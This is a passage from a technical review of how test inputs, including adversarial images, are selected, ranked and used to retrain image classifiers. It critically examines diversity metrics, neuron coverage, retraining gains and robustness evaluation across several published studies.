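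These are the images that attacks affect least, whereas a ranking by sensitivity would put the most easily affected images first. The result does not necessarily contradict that of Ye and colleagues, who kept the easy images in training and chose only which ones to attack, while Ramesh and colleagues removed the difficult images altogether.

Both experiments suggest that selection can help when computation is limited. They do not show that ranking a fixed pool of old adversarial inputs would help, because both teams made new attacks against the current model throughout training. Both teams also judged their selections by the trained model, the standard Ghamizi and colleagues recommend. Their results therefore count against the finding that selection hurts, but not against that standard.

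### Testing a model that nobody will retrain

The standard is harder to defend for audits. A company deciding whether to buy a model, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, may be unable to retrain it. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat finding faults, estimating accuracy and guiding retraining as separate aims. Liu and colleagues give the example of engineers who repeat their tests after each change to a system but may not be able to run all of them every time. These engineers benefit from seeing likely failures first.

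An auditor can still accept the point about near-copies, since a buyer learns little more from forty versions of a misread 7 than from one. But the auditor also needs to know how many distinct faults a model has and how serious they are, and retraining gain doesn't measure either. A fault that is hard to repair may be an especially good reason to reject the model.

Retraining gain also depends on how the engineer retrains. Zhang and colleagues tested a model that predicts steering angles from road images, using a pool that was half adversarial. Averaged over the selection methods, retraining on the selected images alone raised their accuracy measure by about 8 percentage points. Adding the original training data increased the gain to about 28 points. For an attacked model that detects malicious Android apps, retraining on the selected apps alone gave a gain of about 4 points, but adding the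 original data reduced it to less than 2. The methods' rankings for retraining also shifted considerably with the budget, while their rankings for the other two aims were largely stable. A single retraining run is therefore weak evidence for preferring one selection method to another.

### Checks in studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent testing studies have adopted some of the recommended checks, mainly those that apply to any retraining experiment. Zhang and colleagues exclude the selected inputs from the evaluation and include random selection as a baseline. Liu and colleagues use a held-out test set and average over five runs. Neither team measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack or compares its retraining with adversarial training. Li and colleagues compare DuFP with 23 other methods but do not retrain a model. Rahman and Eisty evaluate their retrained models on a random tenth of the same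 adversarial pools they select from.

Test data can still leak into retraining through the seed images. In *FuzzInsight* (2026), a search program alters test images (the seeds) with effects such as fog and motion blur until the model misclassifies them, and the model then trains on the results. The model has therefore trained on altered versions of images in the original test set, which the study calls an independent benchmark because retraining does not use it directly. The study also measures robustness on altered images that the program found under different coverage criteria. Those searches start from the same seeds, and one search strategy used up to 99.4% of the available CIFAR-100 seeds, so the training and evaluation images probably share most of their originals.

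A baseline retrained on attacked images is also easy to misread if the evaluation uses the same attack. In *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026), models retrained on PGD images did best against new PGD images, which the paper attributes to their exposure to PGD during training. Only a test with a different and stronger attack could show how much of their advantage extends beyond PGD.

AutoAttack is more common in research on adversarial robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity partly to its fixed settings and its automatic checks that each attack has run long enough. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) also uses AutoAttack, and it uses attacked validation images to decide when to stop adversarial training early, because long training can make a model less robust even while its training loss keeps falling. The control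 for extra epochs has to allow for this, because a selection method may look better than it is if the control model trains for too long and loses robustness.

Even AutoAttack can miss weaknesses. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) cites an earlier finding by Tramèr and colleagues that AutoAttack had overestimated the robust accuracy of several models. Testers can supplement it with adaptive attacks designed for the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues recommended these in a 2019 checklist, the year before AutoAttack appeared.

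## How diversity is measured, and whether sensitive inputs are less diverse

Whether a selection of test inputs is repetitive can depend on whether testers compare the inputs or the ways the model fails on them. For example, ten people may write a 7 in ten different styles, and a model may classify them all as 1s. Conversely, an attacker can use JSMA to alter one image of a 7 to target each of the nine wrong digits, which may produce nine very similar images that the model misclassifies in nine different ways.

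Fault types and clusters of misclassified inputs measure how varied the failures are. Geometric diversity measures how varied the inputs are, whether or not they fail. Neuron coverage measures how much of the network the inputs activate, which may not correspond to the variety of either the failures or the inputs.

### Fault types and the area ratio

A model with $N$ classes has $N(N-1)$ possible fault types, or 90 for the ten digits. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has only two, so a tester will usually find both right away and learn nothing about variety from the count. With 100 classes there are 9,900, so counting the types found is close to counting failures. Liu and colleagues found 374 fault types in a selection of 500 CIFAR-100 images, so at most 126 of those types can have occurred more than once.

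A plain count ignores how early each type appears. Some researchers therefore use the ratio of the area under the curve (RAUC), which compares a ranking with a perfect one. If a selection has $S$ inputs, the pool contains $K$ fault types, and $u_j$ is the number of different types among the first $j$ inputs, then

$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{S} u_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{S} \min(j, K)}$$

In a perfect ranking, every input reveals a new fault type until no types are left. The table shows three rankings of five inputs from a pool with three fault types, A, B and C.

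| Inputs in order | Types found so far | RAUC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, A, pass | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 12/12 = 1 |
| A, A, B, pass, C | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| A, A, A, A, A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

The last ranking has the lowest score even though all five inputs fail. Liu and colleagues also report a measure called RAUC, but theirs counts misclassifications instead of fault types, so the same ranking would get a perfect score. RAUC figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

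If a researcher sets $K$ to 90 and the pool contains only 60 fault types, no ranking can reach 1. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this by counting only the fault types that the whole pool produces.

Both the count and the ratio also rise when a selection contains more failures. Suppose 90 fault types are equally common and a tester draws failures at random. Forty failures will cover about 32 types on average, and 80 will cover about 53. A method that finds twice as many failures will therefore look much more diverse without choosing more varied ones. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* describes a selection method, DeepFeature, that found more fault types than its rivals in most tests, and presents this as the reason it also found more failures. But DeepFeature could equally have found more fault types because it found more failures.

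### Geometric diversity

Geometric diversity treats each image as a vector of features and measures the volume that the vectors span. If $V$ is a matrix with one row of features per image, the geometric diversity of a set $S$ is

$$G(S) = \det\big(V V^{\top}\big)$$

which is the squared volume. For two images, the volume is the area of a parallelogram. If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, then

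$$G = \det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - c^2$$

Two near-copies with a cosine similarity of 0.99 score about 0.02, while two unlike images with a cosine similarity of 0.2 score 0.96, about 48 times as much.

Adding an image to a set multiplies the score by the squared distance between its feature vector and the closest combination of the vectors already in the set. A near-copy at a distance of 0.1 therefore cuts the score to a hundredth of its previous value, and an exact duplicate cuts it to zero, however varied the other images are. This makes the measure very good at detecting repeats, but a single duplicate can hide all the variety in the rest of a set.

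In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who later developed DeepGD, remove duplicates before calculating the score. They use its logarithm because the determinant of a large matrix can be too big for a computer to store. With 512 features per image, any set of more than 512 images scores zero, so larger sets need features from a layer that provides more.

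To check that the score increases with visible variety, they drew 20 sets of 100 images from a single class and gradually replaced images until each set covered all ten classes. Geometric diversity rose at every step. The standard deviation of the features mostly rose too, but it can mislead because a set made of two tight groups far apart can outscore a set in which every image differs. A third measure, based on how much a file-compression program can shrink the set, hardly changed and took about an hour per set.

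The features come from VGG-16, not from the model under test. They suit a tester who wants to know whether two images look alike, and with them three attacked versions of the same image of a 4 should count as near-copies. But two attacks on one image may also count as repeats when they exploit different weaknesses in the model under test.

### Clusters of misclassified inputs

Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted a count of failures that was finer than fault types and closer to a count of causes. They grouped misclassified images as follows:

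1. Collect the images that the model misclassifies in its training and test data, and compute 512 VGG-16 features for each. Add the true label and the predicted label as two more features.
2. Compress the features into fewer dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar items close together.
3. Run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that marks dense groups as clusters and sets isolated items aside as noise.

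They counted each cluster as one fault. In five of their six combinations of dataset and model, they found between 137 and 187 clusters, although ten classes allow only 90 fault types (pairs of true and predicted classes). Some fault types must therefore contain more than one cluster. For example, sevens misread as 1 because of a short top stroke could form one cluster, and sevens misread as 1 because of a slant could form another.

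The number of clusters depends on the settings, which were chosen from more than 500 configurations for each model using two standard scores of cluster quality and an inspection of the results. Images that fit no cluster, between 3% and 9% of the misclassified test images, were discarded as noise, so a fault that causes only one or two errors is likely to go uncounted. Retraining on part of a cluster corrected errors on other images in that cluster more often than errors on images elsewhere, so the clusters are not arbitrary.

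### How closely diversity tracks faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether more varied test sets reveal more faults. For each of the six combinations, they drew 60 random sets of ordinary test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They then calculated the rank correlation between a set's diversity and the number of clusters it covered.

The correlation with faults was positive and statistically significant in all 30 cases for geometric diversity, in 10 for standard deviation, and in 0 to 5 for each of the seven coverage criteria tested, including neuron coverage.

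The correlation is consistent but weak. For the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models and one of the CIFAR-10 models, it was between 0.25 and 0.39, so differences in diversity account for roughly 6% to 15% of the variation in how the sets rank by faults found. Aghababaeyan and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to imprecise clusters. The diversity score and the clusters both use VGG-16 features, which could produce the correlation on their own. To test this, they checked whether sets that covered more clusters of the whole test data, including correctly classified images, also covered more faults. They found no significant positive correlation in eight checks on two models.

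Preliminary experiments showed no significant correlation between diversity and the number of misclassified images. The researchers take this as a further reason to count faults instead. A supporter of directed testing could take the same result as confirmation that diversity does not help to find wrong answers. Both readings fit the data, because among random sets of the same size, the more diverse ones had failures in slightly more clusters but did not have noticeably more failures.

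The study does not establish whether the link between diversity and faults is equally strong among top-ranked inputs. A random set of ordinary images contains mostly passes, whereas a ranked selection of adversarial inputs may contain mostly failures, which could make the link stronger or weaker.

### Why higher neuron coverage can make a test set worse

Neuron coverage imitates code coverage, the share of a program's code that a test suite runs. For a test set $T$, a network with neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$,

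$$\mathrm{NC}_t(T) = \frac{\big|\{\, n \in N : \text{some } x \in T \text{ gives } \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

where $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the neuron's output, rescaled within its layer to run from 0 to 1. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, illustrate this with a network of six neurons. One input takes four of them above 0, so coverage at that threshold is 67%. Only one neuron exceeds 0.75, so at that threshold coverage is 17%.

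Neuron coverage depends largely on the threshold. In their experiments, sets of 100 unaltered images covered an average of 86% of neurons at a threshold of 0 but only 1% at 0.75. Adding near-copies to a set never lowers its coverage, because a neuron counts as covered however many inputs activate it. A set with one image of each digit could therefore have almost the same coverage as a set with a thousand near-copies of each.

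Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage produces better test sets. They modified PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small alteration that causes an error, by adding a term that favours inputs that activate neurons more evenly. They varied the term's weight and made 2,095 test sets for eight models. Six of the models classify MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, and two predict steering angles.

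The attacks succeeded on an average of 65% of images with no weight on coverage, and on 35% with the highest weight. Some decline is unsurprising, because the coverage term competes with the aim of causing an error. The correlation between coverage and attack success was strongly positive in only two of 64 combinations of model, attack and threshold, and negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

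Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured how evenly the model's predictions were spread across the classes, and found that raising coverage could make them less even. For one MNIST network, they started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of all predictions were "8", up from 10%. Images of an 8 already activated more neurons than images of most other digits, whatever the threshold, so the easiest way to activate more neurons was to make other digits resemble an 8 to the model.

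This example shows how bias can arise, but the wider results don't show that it usually does. The correlation between coverage and evenness of predictions was strongly positive in just three of 64 cases, but it was negative in only 21. Averaged over the models, it was slightly positive for both attacks at every threshold. The abstract's claim that higher coverage leads to more biased predictions is therefore too general. Elsewhere, Harel-Canada and colleagues more carefully describe their result as a lack of correlation and say they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

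Their experiment generated new inputs, whereas test prioritisation chooses from existing ones. Ranking by coverage cannot turn a 7 into an 8, but it could favour classes that naturally activate many neurons. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) also offers evidence against coverage as a guide to failures, citing an earlier finding by Yan and colleagues that coverage-driven testing was less effective than gradient-guided testing.

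### A newer coverage criterion and its problems

In 2023, a criterion called NLC replaced the threshold with a measure of spread. For a single neuron, this is the variance of its output over the test set. For a layer, NLC averages the absolute values of the neurons' variances and covariances, and the final score is the sum over all layers. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examined whether NLC works as a coverage criterion.

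A diversity score based on variance can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. If the tester adds two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance drops to 62.5, although the larger set still contains the first two inputs. NLC avoids this by updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the inputs. The score rises from 25 to 62.5 if the tester starts with +5 and −5, but stays at 100 if the tester starts with +10 and −10.

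Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to see how much this matters. The lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the criterion mostly described that layer, although it was meant to describe all of them. They suggest the determinant of the covariance matrix as a better summary of spread. It measures volume, much like geometric diversity, but they acknowledge that it would not solve the other problems.

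A more general objection concerns how researchers validate such measures. NLC's designers assumed that 10,000 ordinary test images must be more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of just 100 images, and they judged coverage criteria by whether they scored the first set higher. Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on whether it is judged by what a person sees or by activity in the network. Two images that look identical to a person can produce very different activity in a network, as adversarial inputs demonstrate.

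Researchers tested whether sets of noisy copies are less diverse by comparing their average pattern of neuron activations with that of the full CIFAR-10 test set. The patterns were almost the same when the copies were made from 100 random images, but the difference was nearly 200 times as large when the 100 images came from a single cluster. The researchers concluded that sets of noisy copies need not be less diverse.

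That conclusion is too strong if the concern is repetition. This comparison shows whether a set represents the whole test data, but it doesn't detect repetition, because copying every image a hundred times leaves the average pattern unchanged. A hundred well-chosen images may represent 10,000 quite well, and a tester who then runs 10,000 noisy copies of them may still be wasting most of the budget.

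Kim and colleagues also give a reason not to dismiss failed attacks. They altered CIFAR-10 test images with attacks that left the model's predictions unchanged, then ran the altered images on 101 faulty versions of the model. The altered images exposed 46 of the faulty versions, and the original images exposed 44. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that inputs close to a decision boundary can reveal a change in the model even when the current model labels them correctly.

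### Does learning-based testing preserve diversity?

Rahman and Eisty state in their abstract that their method, which ranks inputs by sensitivity, "preserves input diversity". They measured the diversity of the failures, using the RAUC for fault types, but not how much the selected images resemble one another.

The table shows their results averaged over the 24 comparisons on adversarial MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images. The last column gives the number of comparisons in which learning-based testing scored higher than the method in that row.

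| Ranking | Average RAUC | Learning-based testing higher |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 0.75 | 6 of 24 |
| KDE | 0.71 | 5 of 24 |
| MaxP | 0.59 | 7 of 24 |
| DeepGini | 0.58 | 7 of 24 |
| PE, another score based on output probabilities | 0.56 | 8 of 24 |
| Learning-based testing | 0.50 | – |
| Neuron activation coverage | 0.49 | 16 of 24 |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 0.49 | 15 of 24 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 17 of 24 |
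| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.45 | 18 of 24 |

Rahman and Eisty say that their method, learning-based testing, ranks third for diversity, after KDE and DSA. It had the highest score in five comparisons, while KDE and DSA each had the highest in nine. By that count it is third, but by average score it ranks sixth of ten.

They also say that learning-based testing outperforms every baseline except KDE and DSA, and shortly afterwards that it outperforms most of the others. The averages contradict the first claim, because all three rankings based on output probabilities did better, and only weakly support the second. Learning-based testing beat four of the seven baselines other than KDE and DSA, two of them by only about 0.01, and fewer than half of all nine.

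The 17 wins out of 24 are weaker evidence of a difference from random selection than they appear, because the 24 comparisons cover only eight pools of inputs. When the results for each pool are averaged over the three kinds of mutation, learning-based testing beat random selection in seven of eight and DeepGini in one of eight. If the method were no better or worse than random selection, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time.

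Its average lead over random selection, about 0.03, is also small compared with the variation in the random scores. For VGG-16 on MNIST with FGSM, random selection scored 0.39, 0.47 and 0.54 in the three comparisons. The kind of mutation determines how many inputs each method selects, which probably explains part of this variation.

Three of KDE's scores and three of DSA's must be wrong, because they exceed 1, the score of a perfect ranking. The highest is 1.036. The lead of these two methods is therefore uncertain. Neuron activation coverage and the method that switches off neurons again have identical scores in all 12 comparisons on ResNet-20.

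The random scores are also hard to reconcile with the reported detection rates, which imply that each selection contained most of its pool. If the pool for ResNet-20 on MNIST with FGSM has 10,000 images, about 4,180 are failures. They belong to at most 90 fault types, an average of at least 46 images per type. In a random order, the first image of a type with 46 images appears at about position 213 on average. Random selection should therefore find most types very early and score close to 1, unless most types are extremely rare, but it scored about 0.37. Fault types missing from the pool cannot explain the low score, because KDE scored as high as 0.95 on the same pool.

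Rahman and Eisty explain the high diversity scores of KDE and DSA by saying that these methods favour inputs unlike the training data and unlike those already chosen. The second part does not follow from their description of the methods, which compare each input only with the training data. KDE also had by far the lowest detection rate, so if the figures are correct, it found many kinds of failure but few failures overall.

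Taken at face value, the results show no sharp drop in the variety of failures. If sensitive inputs came overwhelmingly from one or two boundaries between classes, learning-based testing should have scored well below random selection, and it did not. The DeepGini results are stronger evidence against such a severe skew, since DeepGini beat random selection in 23 of the 24 comparisons.

A second sensitivity score gives a similar answer. NSS, the method that beat random selection on fault types in every test in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, alters each image slightly, for example by rotating or blurring it, and adds up how much the activations of selected neurons change:

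$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sum_{i} \big| N_i(x) - N_i(x') \big|$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, $N_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, and the sum covers the 10% of neurons that react most strongly to such changes. NSS selected from pools of rotated, blurred and similarly altered images, not adversarial ones. In the same tests, rankings by neuron coverage generally did worse than random selection. However, NSS also finds many failures (81.8% of its top 5% of inputs failed on one small MNIST network), and more failures usually bring more fault types. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to compare NSS with a random draw from the failures alone.

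Neither result rules out near-copies within a fault type. If a selection already contains a 4 that the model misclassifies as a 9, adding another such 4 leaves the count of fault types unchanged, whether it is a near-copy or comes from a different writer. The choice of measure can also greatly affect how diverse a method's selections appear. DeepGini found fault types faster than random selection in Rahman and Eisty's experiment, but its selections often had the lowest geometric diversity in the *DeepGD* experiments on ordinary images.

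Rahman and Eisty's pools may also have contained few near-copies. They ranked FGSM and JSMA images separately, and each pool appears to contain one attacked version of each test image. A pool that combined several attacks would contain more near-copies, and a model that is sensitive to one version of an image may well be sensitive to the others.

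## Whether retraining on selected adversarial inputs makes a model robust

A model retrained on adversarial inputs usually handles more inputs from the same attack correctly. It may still fail when an attacker makes new inputs against the retrained model, and it may do worse than before on ordinary images. Most studies of test prioritisation measure only accuracy on further inputs from the attack used in retraining, so the gains they report may not show that the model is robust.

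### The results for learning-based testing

Rahman and Eisty set aside a random tenth of each adversarial pool, ranked the remaining inputs with each method, and retrained the model under test on the selected ones. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the inputs set aside, over the same 24 comparisons as before. The last column leaves out the three comparisons for VGG-16 on MNIST with FGSM.

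| Ranking | All 24 comparisons | Without VGG-16 on MNIST with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation coverage | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| Random selection | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| KDE | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Learning-based testing | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| MaxP | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepGini | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| PE | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| DSA | 0.8 | 1.2 |

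Rahman and Eisty conclude that their method gives consistently higher gains than the others. It had the highest gain, or tied for it, in 11 of the 24 comparisons and beat random selection in 16. But its average gain ranked sixth of ten, about three points below random selection's.

One pool accounts for learning-based testing's low average. For VGG-16 on MNIST with FGSM, retraining on the inputs it chose lowered accuracy by 10, 21 and 28 points, while random selection raised it by 14 to 19. Accuracy on that pool was about 61% before retraining, so in the worst case it fell to about a third. Without this pool, learning-based testing would have the highest average, but nothing in the experiment justifies leaving it out. A tester who held out some inputs would notice the drop and could discard the retrained model, but would have wasted the budget.

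Rahman and Eisty do not explain the losses. They appear to have retrained on the selected inputs alone, without the original training data. If the model had mislabelled nearly all of those inputs, retraining included few images that it already labelled correctly, and it could have forgotten how to label such images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same network gained 19 to 25 points when they used JSMA.

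Most of the method's 16 wins over random selection are also small. Ten were by less than 1.5 points, and the other six, all from ResNet-20 on MNIST, were by 3 to 10 points. A one-point lead means little because the results of random selection varied so much. On the JSMA pool for the same ResNet-20 model, random selection changed accuracy by +0.8, +13.7 and −1.9 points in the three comparisons, although only chance and the number of selected inputs should have differed between them.

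The evaluation is also narrow. The held-out inputs came from the same attack, at the same strength and against the same original model, as the retraining inputs. Rahman and Eisty also call them the validation set. If they used that set to decide when to stop training, the reported gains are somewhat too high for every method. They do not report clean accuracy, accuracy under an attack the model had not trained on, or a comparison with adversarial training. They already had an FGSM pool and a JSMA pool for each model, so they could have tested each retrained model on the other pool with little extra work. The experiment shows that most selections helped a model fit one attack, but not whether any made it robust.

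### Retraining guided by surprise and uncertainty

In an earlier study, *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* (2022), Durán, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues examined how few inputs a tester needs for retraining. They ranked training images by neuron coverage, by the two forms of surprise adequacy (LSA and DSA) or at random. They used the GTSRB dataset (photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes) and the Intel dataset (photographs of landscapes and streets in six classes). They added FGSM versions of some training images to the original training set, retrained on 20 different numbers of top-ranked images, and reported the number that gave the highest accuracy. They measured accuracy on a mixture of the original test images and their FGSM versions.

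Retraining the already trained traffic-sign network raised its accuracy on this mixture from 58.9% to 95.3% with DSA and 93.6% with random selection. DSA reached its best result with 14,400 of the 36,366 available images, while random selection used all of them. On the Intel images, DSA reached 69.5% accuracy with 84% of the images, and random selection reached 68.6% with 93%. When retraining used adversarial images alone, random selection gave the best traffic-sign result and used the fewest images.

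These differences are partly noise. In the traffic-sign experiment, neuron coverage, like random selection, reached its best accuracy (92.7%) only with all 36,366 images. Both methods had then used the same training images, so the 0.9-point difference between them can't come from their choice of images. Reporting the best accuracy across 20 sizes adds more noise, especially to the number of images a method seems to need, because a small chance rise at one size can move the peak a long way.

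Durán et al. (2023) extended the study under the same title, using five datasets and three attacks (FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner's attack). They also added DeepGini and entropy, which changed the recommendation. In the earlier version, surprise adequacy was best in five of six experiments. In the extended study, one of these two uncertainty scores was best in nine of 15 experiments and within 0.1 points of the best in two more.

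Averaged over the 15 experiments, the best accuracy was only about 0.3 points higher with either uncertainty score than with random selection, and the largest gap between any two methods in one experiment was 2.4 points. The saving in images was sometimes large. On MNIST, DeepGini reached 99.2% accuracy with 11,200 of 55,998 images, whereas random selection reached 98.8% with 53,200. On this evidence, ranking inputs can reduce the number of images needed for retraining but hardly changes the accuracy eventually reached.

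Durán et al. made the attacked test images before retraining, so their accuracy figures do not measure robust accuracy either. Combining original and attacked images in one figure can also hide a loss. If half the test set is original and half is attacked, a model that loses 5 points on the original images and gains 20 on the attacked ones shows a combined gain of 7.5 points.

### First-order loss

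In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for a score that directly measures how useful an input is for retraining. They started from adversarial training, which works best when the attack finds the alteration that raises the loss most. By that reasoning, the useful test inputs are those close to the worst alteration allowed. An input's loss alone doesn't show how close it is, because the loss reaches high values much more easily around some images than around others.

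Their score, first-order loss, estimates how much further an attacker could raise the loss without leaving the permitted region. Let $x_0$ be the original image, $x_t$ the altered one, $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x_t$, and $\mathcal{X}$ the set of images within the permitted distance of $x_0$. The score is

$$c(x_t) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \langle x - x_t,\; g \rangle$$

If no pixel may change by more than ε, this has an exact solution:

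$$c(x_t) = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 - \langle x_t - x_0,\; g \rangle$$

The first term is the largest rise the gradient predicts for any permitted change to the original image. The second is the rise it predicts for the change the attack has made. Suppose an image has two pixels, ε is 0.1 and the gradient is (2, −1). The first term is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. If the attack has only raised the first pixel by 0.1, the second term is 0.2 and the score is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If it has also lowered the second pixel by 0.1, the second term is 0.3 and the score is zero. A low score is therefore supposed to indicate a strong attack.

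When alterations are limited by straight-line distance instead of by the change to each pixel, Wang, Chen and colleagues use $c(x_t) = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$. This leaves out the second term because their derivation assumes the attacker can move a full ε from the altered image instead of from the original. The shorter formula measures how steep the loss is at the altered image, not how close the attack is to its limit, so an attack that has already gone as far as allowed in the best direction can still get a high score.

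A failed attack may also score as low as a very strong one, because the gradient is close to zero when a model is nearly certain of the correct label. Wang, Chen and colleagues found lower scores on models retrained with more adversarial inputs and took this as evidence that the score tracks robustness. But a model whose gradients have become too small for PGD to follow would also produce low scores without being robust.

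Two methods use the score to select inputs. One fills half the budget with the highest-scoring inputs and half with the lowest-scoring, to mix weak and strong attacks. The other divides the range of scores into equal intervals and draws the same number of inputs at random from each. Both are therefore meant to vary the strength of the attacks, but not the images or the kinds of error.

The experiments tested both methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, retraining on between 1% and 10% of a large set of generated inputs. In all but one case, both methods improved accuracy on FGSM and PGD images more than DeepGini did. When the retraining inputs came from those two attacks, the improvement was about 30% larger than DeepGini's on average. The experiments did not compare the methods with random selection, so part of the advantage could come from a weakness of DeepGini, which tended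 to choose inputs with low loss.

It is less clear how far the improvement extends to new attacks. Their definition of robustness requires attacking the model being evaluated, but they describe making one set of 20,000 attacked images per dataset. If they reused that set for every retrained model, they measured accuracy on old attacks. The CIFAR-10 attacks were also mild, with FGSM changing each pixel by 0.01, about a third of the usual limit.

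The evaluation was broader than most because models retrained on FGSM and PGD images were also tested on inputs from three programs that search for images with high neuron coverage. Accuracy on these inputs was on average 19 to 26 points lower than on FGSM and PGD images. On CIFAR-10, the models retrained with the half-and-half selection labelled only 18% to 25% of the new inputs correctly, and those retrained with DeepGini 9% to 13%. Selection by first-order loss still gave the highest accuracy, but much of what the models had learned applied only to the attacks they had trained on.

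In a separate test, Wang, Chen and colleagues used the score to generate inputs and compared their program with ADAPT, one of the coverage-guided programs. In 20 minutes, their program found about 13,700 failures on average, and ADAPT found about 17,900. But retraining on the failures their program found raised accuracy on attacked images by 51 points, compared with 34 for ADAPT's.

Ghamizi and colleagues later got poor results with first-order loss under AutoAttack, although training had broken down in two of their six runs.

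### Selection tested with AutoAttack

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Active Learning*, compared selection methods with random selection by testing the trained models against AutoAttack. Active learning starts with a small labelled set and repeatedly chooses more images to label and train on. Guo and colleagues used the methods to choose ordinary images, then attacked those images with PGD and trained on the results instead of the originals. On CIFAR-10 they began with 1,000 images and added 500 in each of 48 rounds.

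They tested ten existing methods, including DeepGini, MCP and Core-set, which picks images unlike those already chosen. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training for four of the six networks. They developed DRE afterwards. The last row shows the result of adversarial training on every image.

| Selection | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
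| DeepGini | 51.2% | 18.1% | 23.3% | 32.7% |
| MCP | 51.7% | 19.0% | 22.3% | 33.4% |
| Core-set | 53.8% | 22.8% | 23.7% | 34.1% |
| Random selection | 63.9% | 31.9% | 28.2% | 37.4% |
| DRE | 67.7% | 33.8% | 29.8% | 38.7% |
| All images | 76.2% | 34.1% | 35.9% | 42.7% |

Random selection beat all ten existing methods on all six networks. The methods that spread their choices did slightly better than DeepGini in most cases but still much worse than random selection.

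Guo and colleagues attribute this to the unusual images that the methods choose. For each method, they compared the entropy distribution of the chosen images with that of all the candidates. On SVHN, the more the two distributions differed, the less robust the resulting model was, with an average correlation of −0.65 over 18 rounds. The 11 methods compared differ in many ways, so the correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

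Their own method, density-based robust sampling with entropy (DRE), makes the chosen images match the candidates in this respect:

1. Compute the entropy of the model's output for every candidate.
2. Divide the range of entropy into 50 intervals and find the share of candidates in each.
3. Draw images at random from each interval in proportion to its share.
4. Make PGD versions of the chosen images, train on them, and return to step 1.

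If 10% of the candidates have high entropy, 50 of the next 500 images will too. DeepGini would select all 500 images from the high-entropy group if it contained that many.

At the end of training, DRE beat random selection by 1.1 to 3.8 points on five of the six networks and lost by 0.4 on the other. A third of the way through, it was ahead on four and slightly behind on two. The largest lead, almost four points on MNIST, is hard to explain because random selection produces nearly the same mixture as DRE. If a group makes up 10% of the candidates, a random draw of 500 images will usually include 43 to 57 from that group, so DRE corrects only small deviations. Each result averages only three runs, so another team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

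Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to ordinary retraining. They selected between 1% and 10% of a test set, made adversarial versions of those images, and added them to the training data of a model they had already trained. On Fashion-MNIST, DRE outperformed random selection by 5 points when they selected 1% of the test set and by 8 points when they selected 4%. Its leads were about 2 points on MNIST and between 0.1 and 1.4 points on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

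The additional epochs of training, rather than the selected inputs, probably caused most of the improvement over the original model. On CIFAR-10, selecting 1% of the test set added at most 100 images to the 50,000 used for training. Yet under every selection method, clean accuracy for ResNet18 rose from 73% to between 79% and 83%, and robust accuracy rose by two to three points. Training a model for the same extra time without the selected images would have tested this explanation. The robust accuracies reported for two of the CIFAR-10 networks are also identical across all methods, which suggests a copying error.

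### Choosing data for adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly moved from selecting adversarial inputs that have already been generated to selecting which images to use in adversarial training. The question is then whether deliberate selection works better than random selection that takes the same amount of computation.

Ye and colleagues report the largest advantage. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was about ten points higher when they attacked a quarter of each batch chosen by margin than when they attacked a random quarter. They weighted each image by one divided by the size of its margin, so they were most likely to attack images close to a decision boundary. Images the model got badly wrong received as little weight as those it got clearly right. They chose images at random for the first two epochs, when the margins carried little information.

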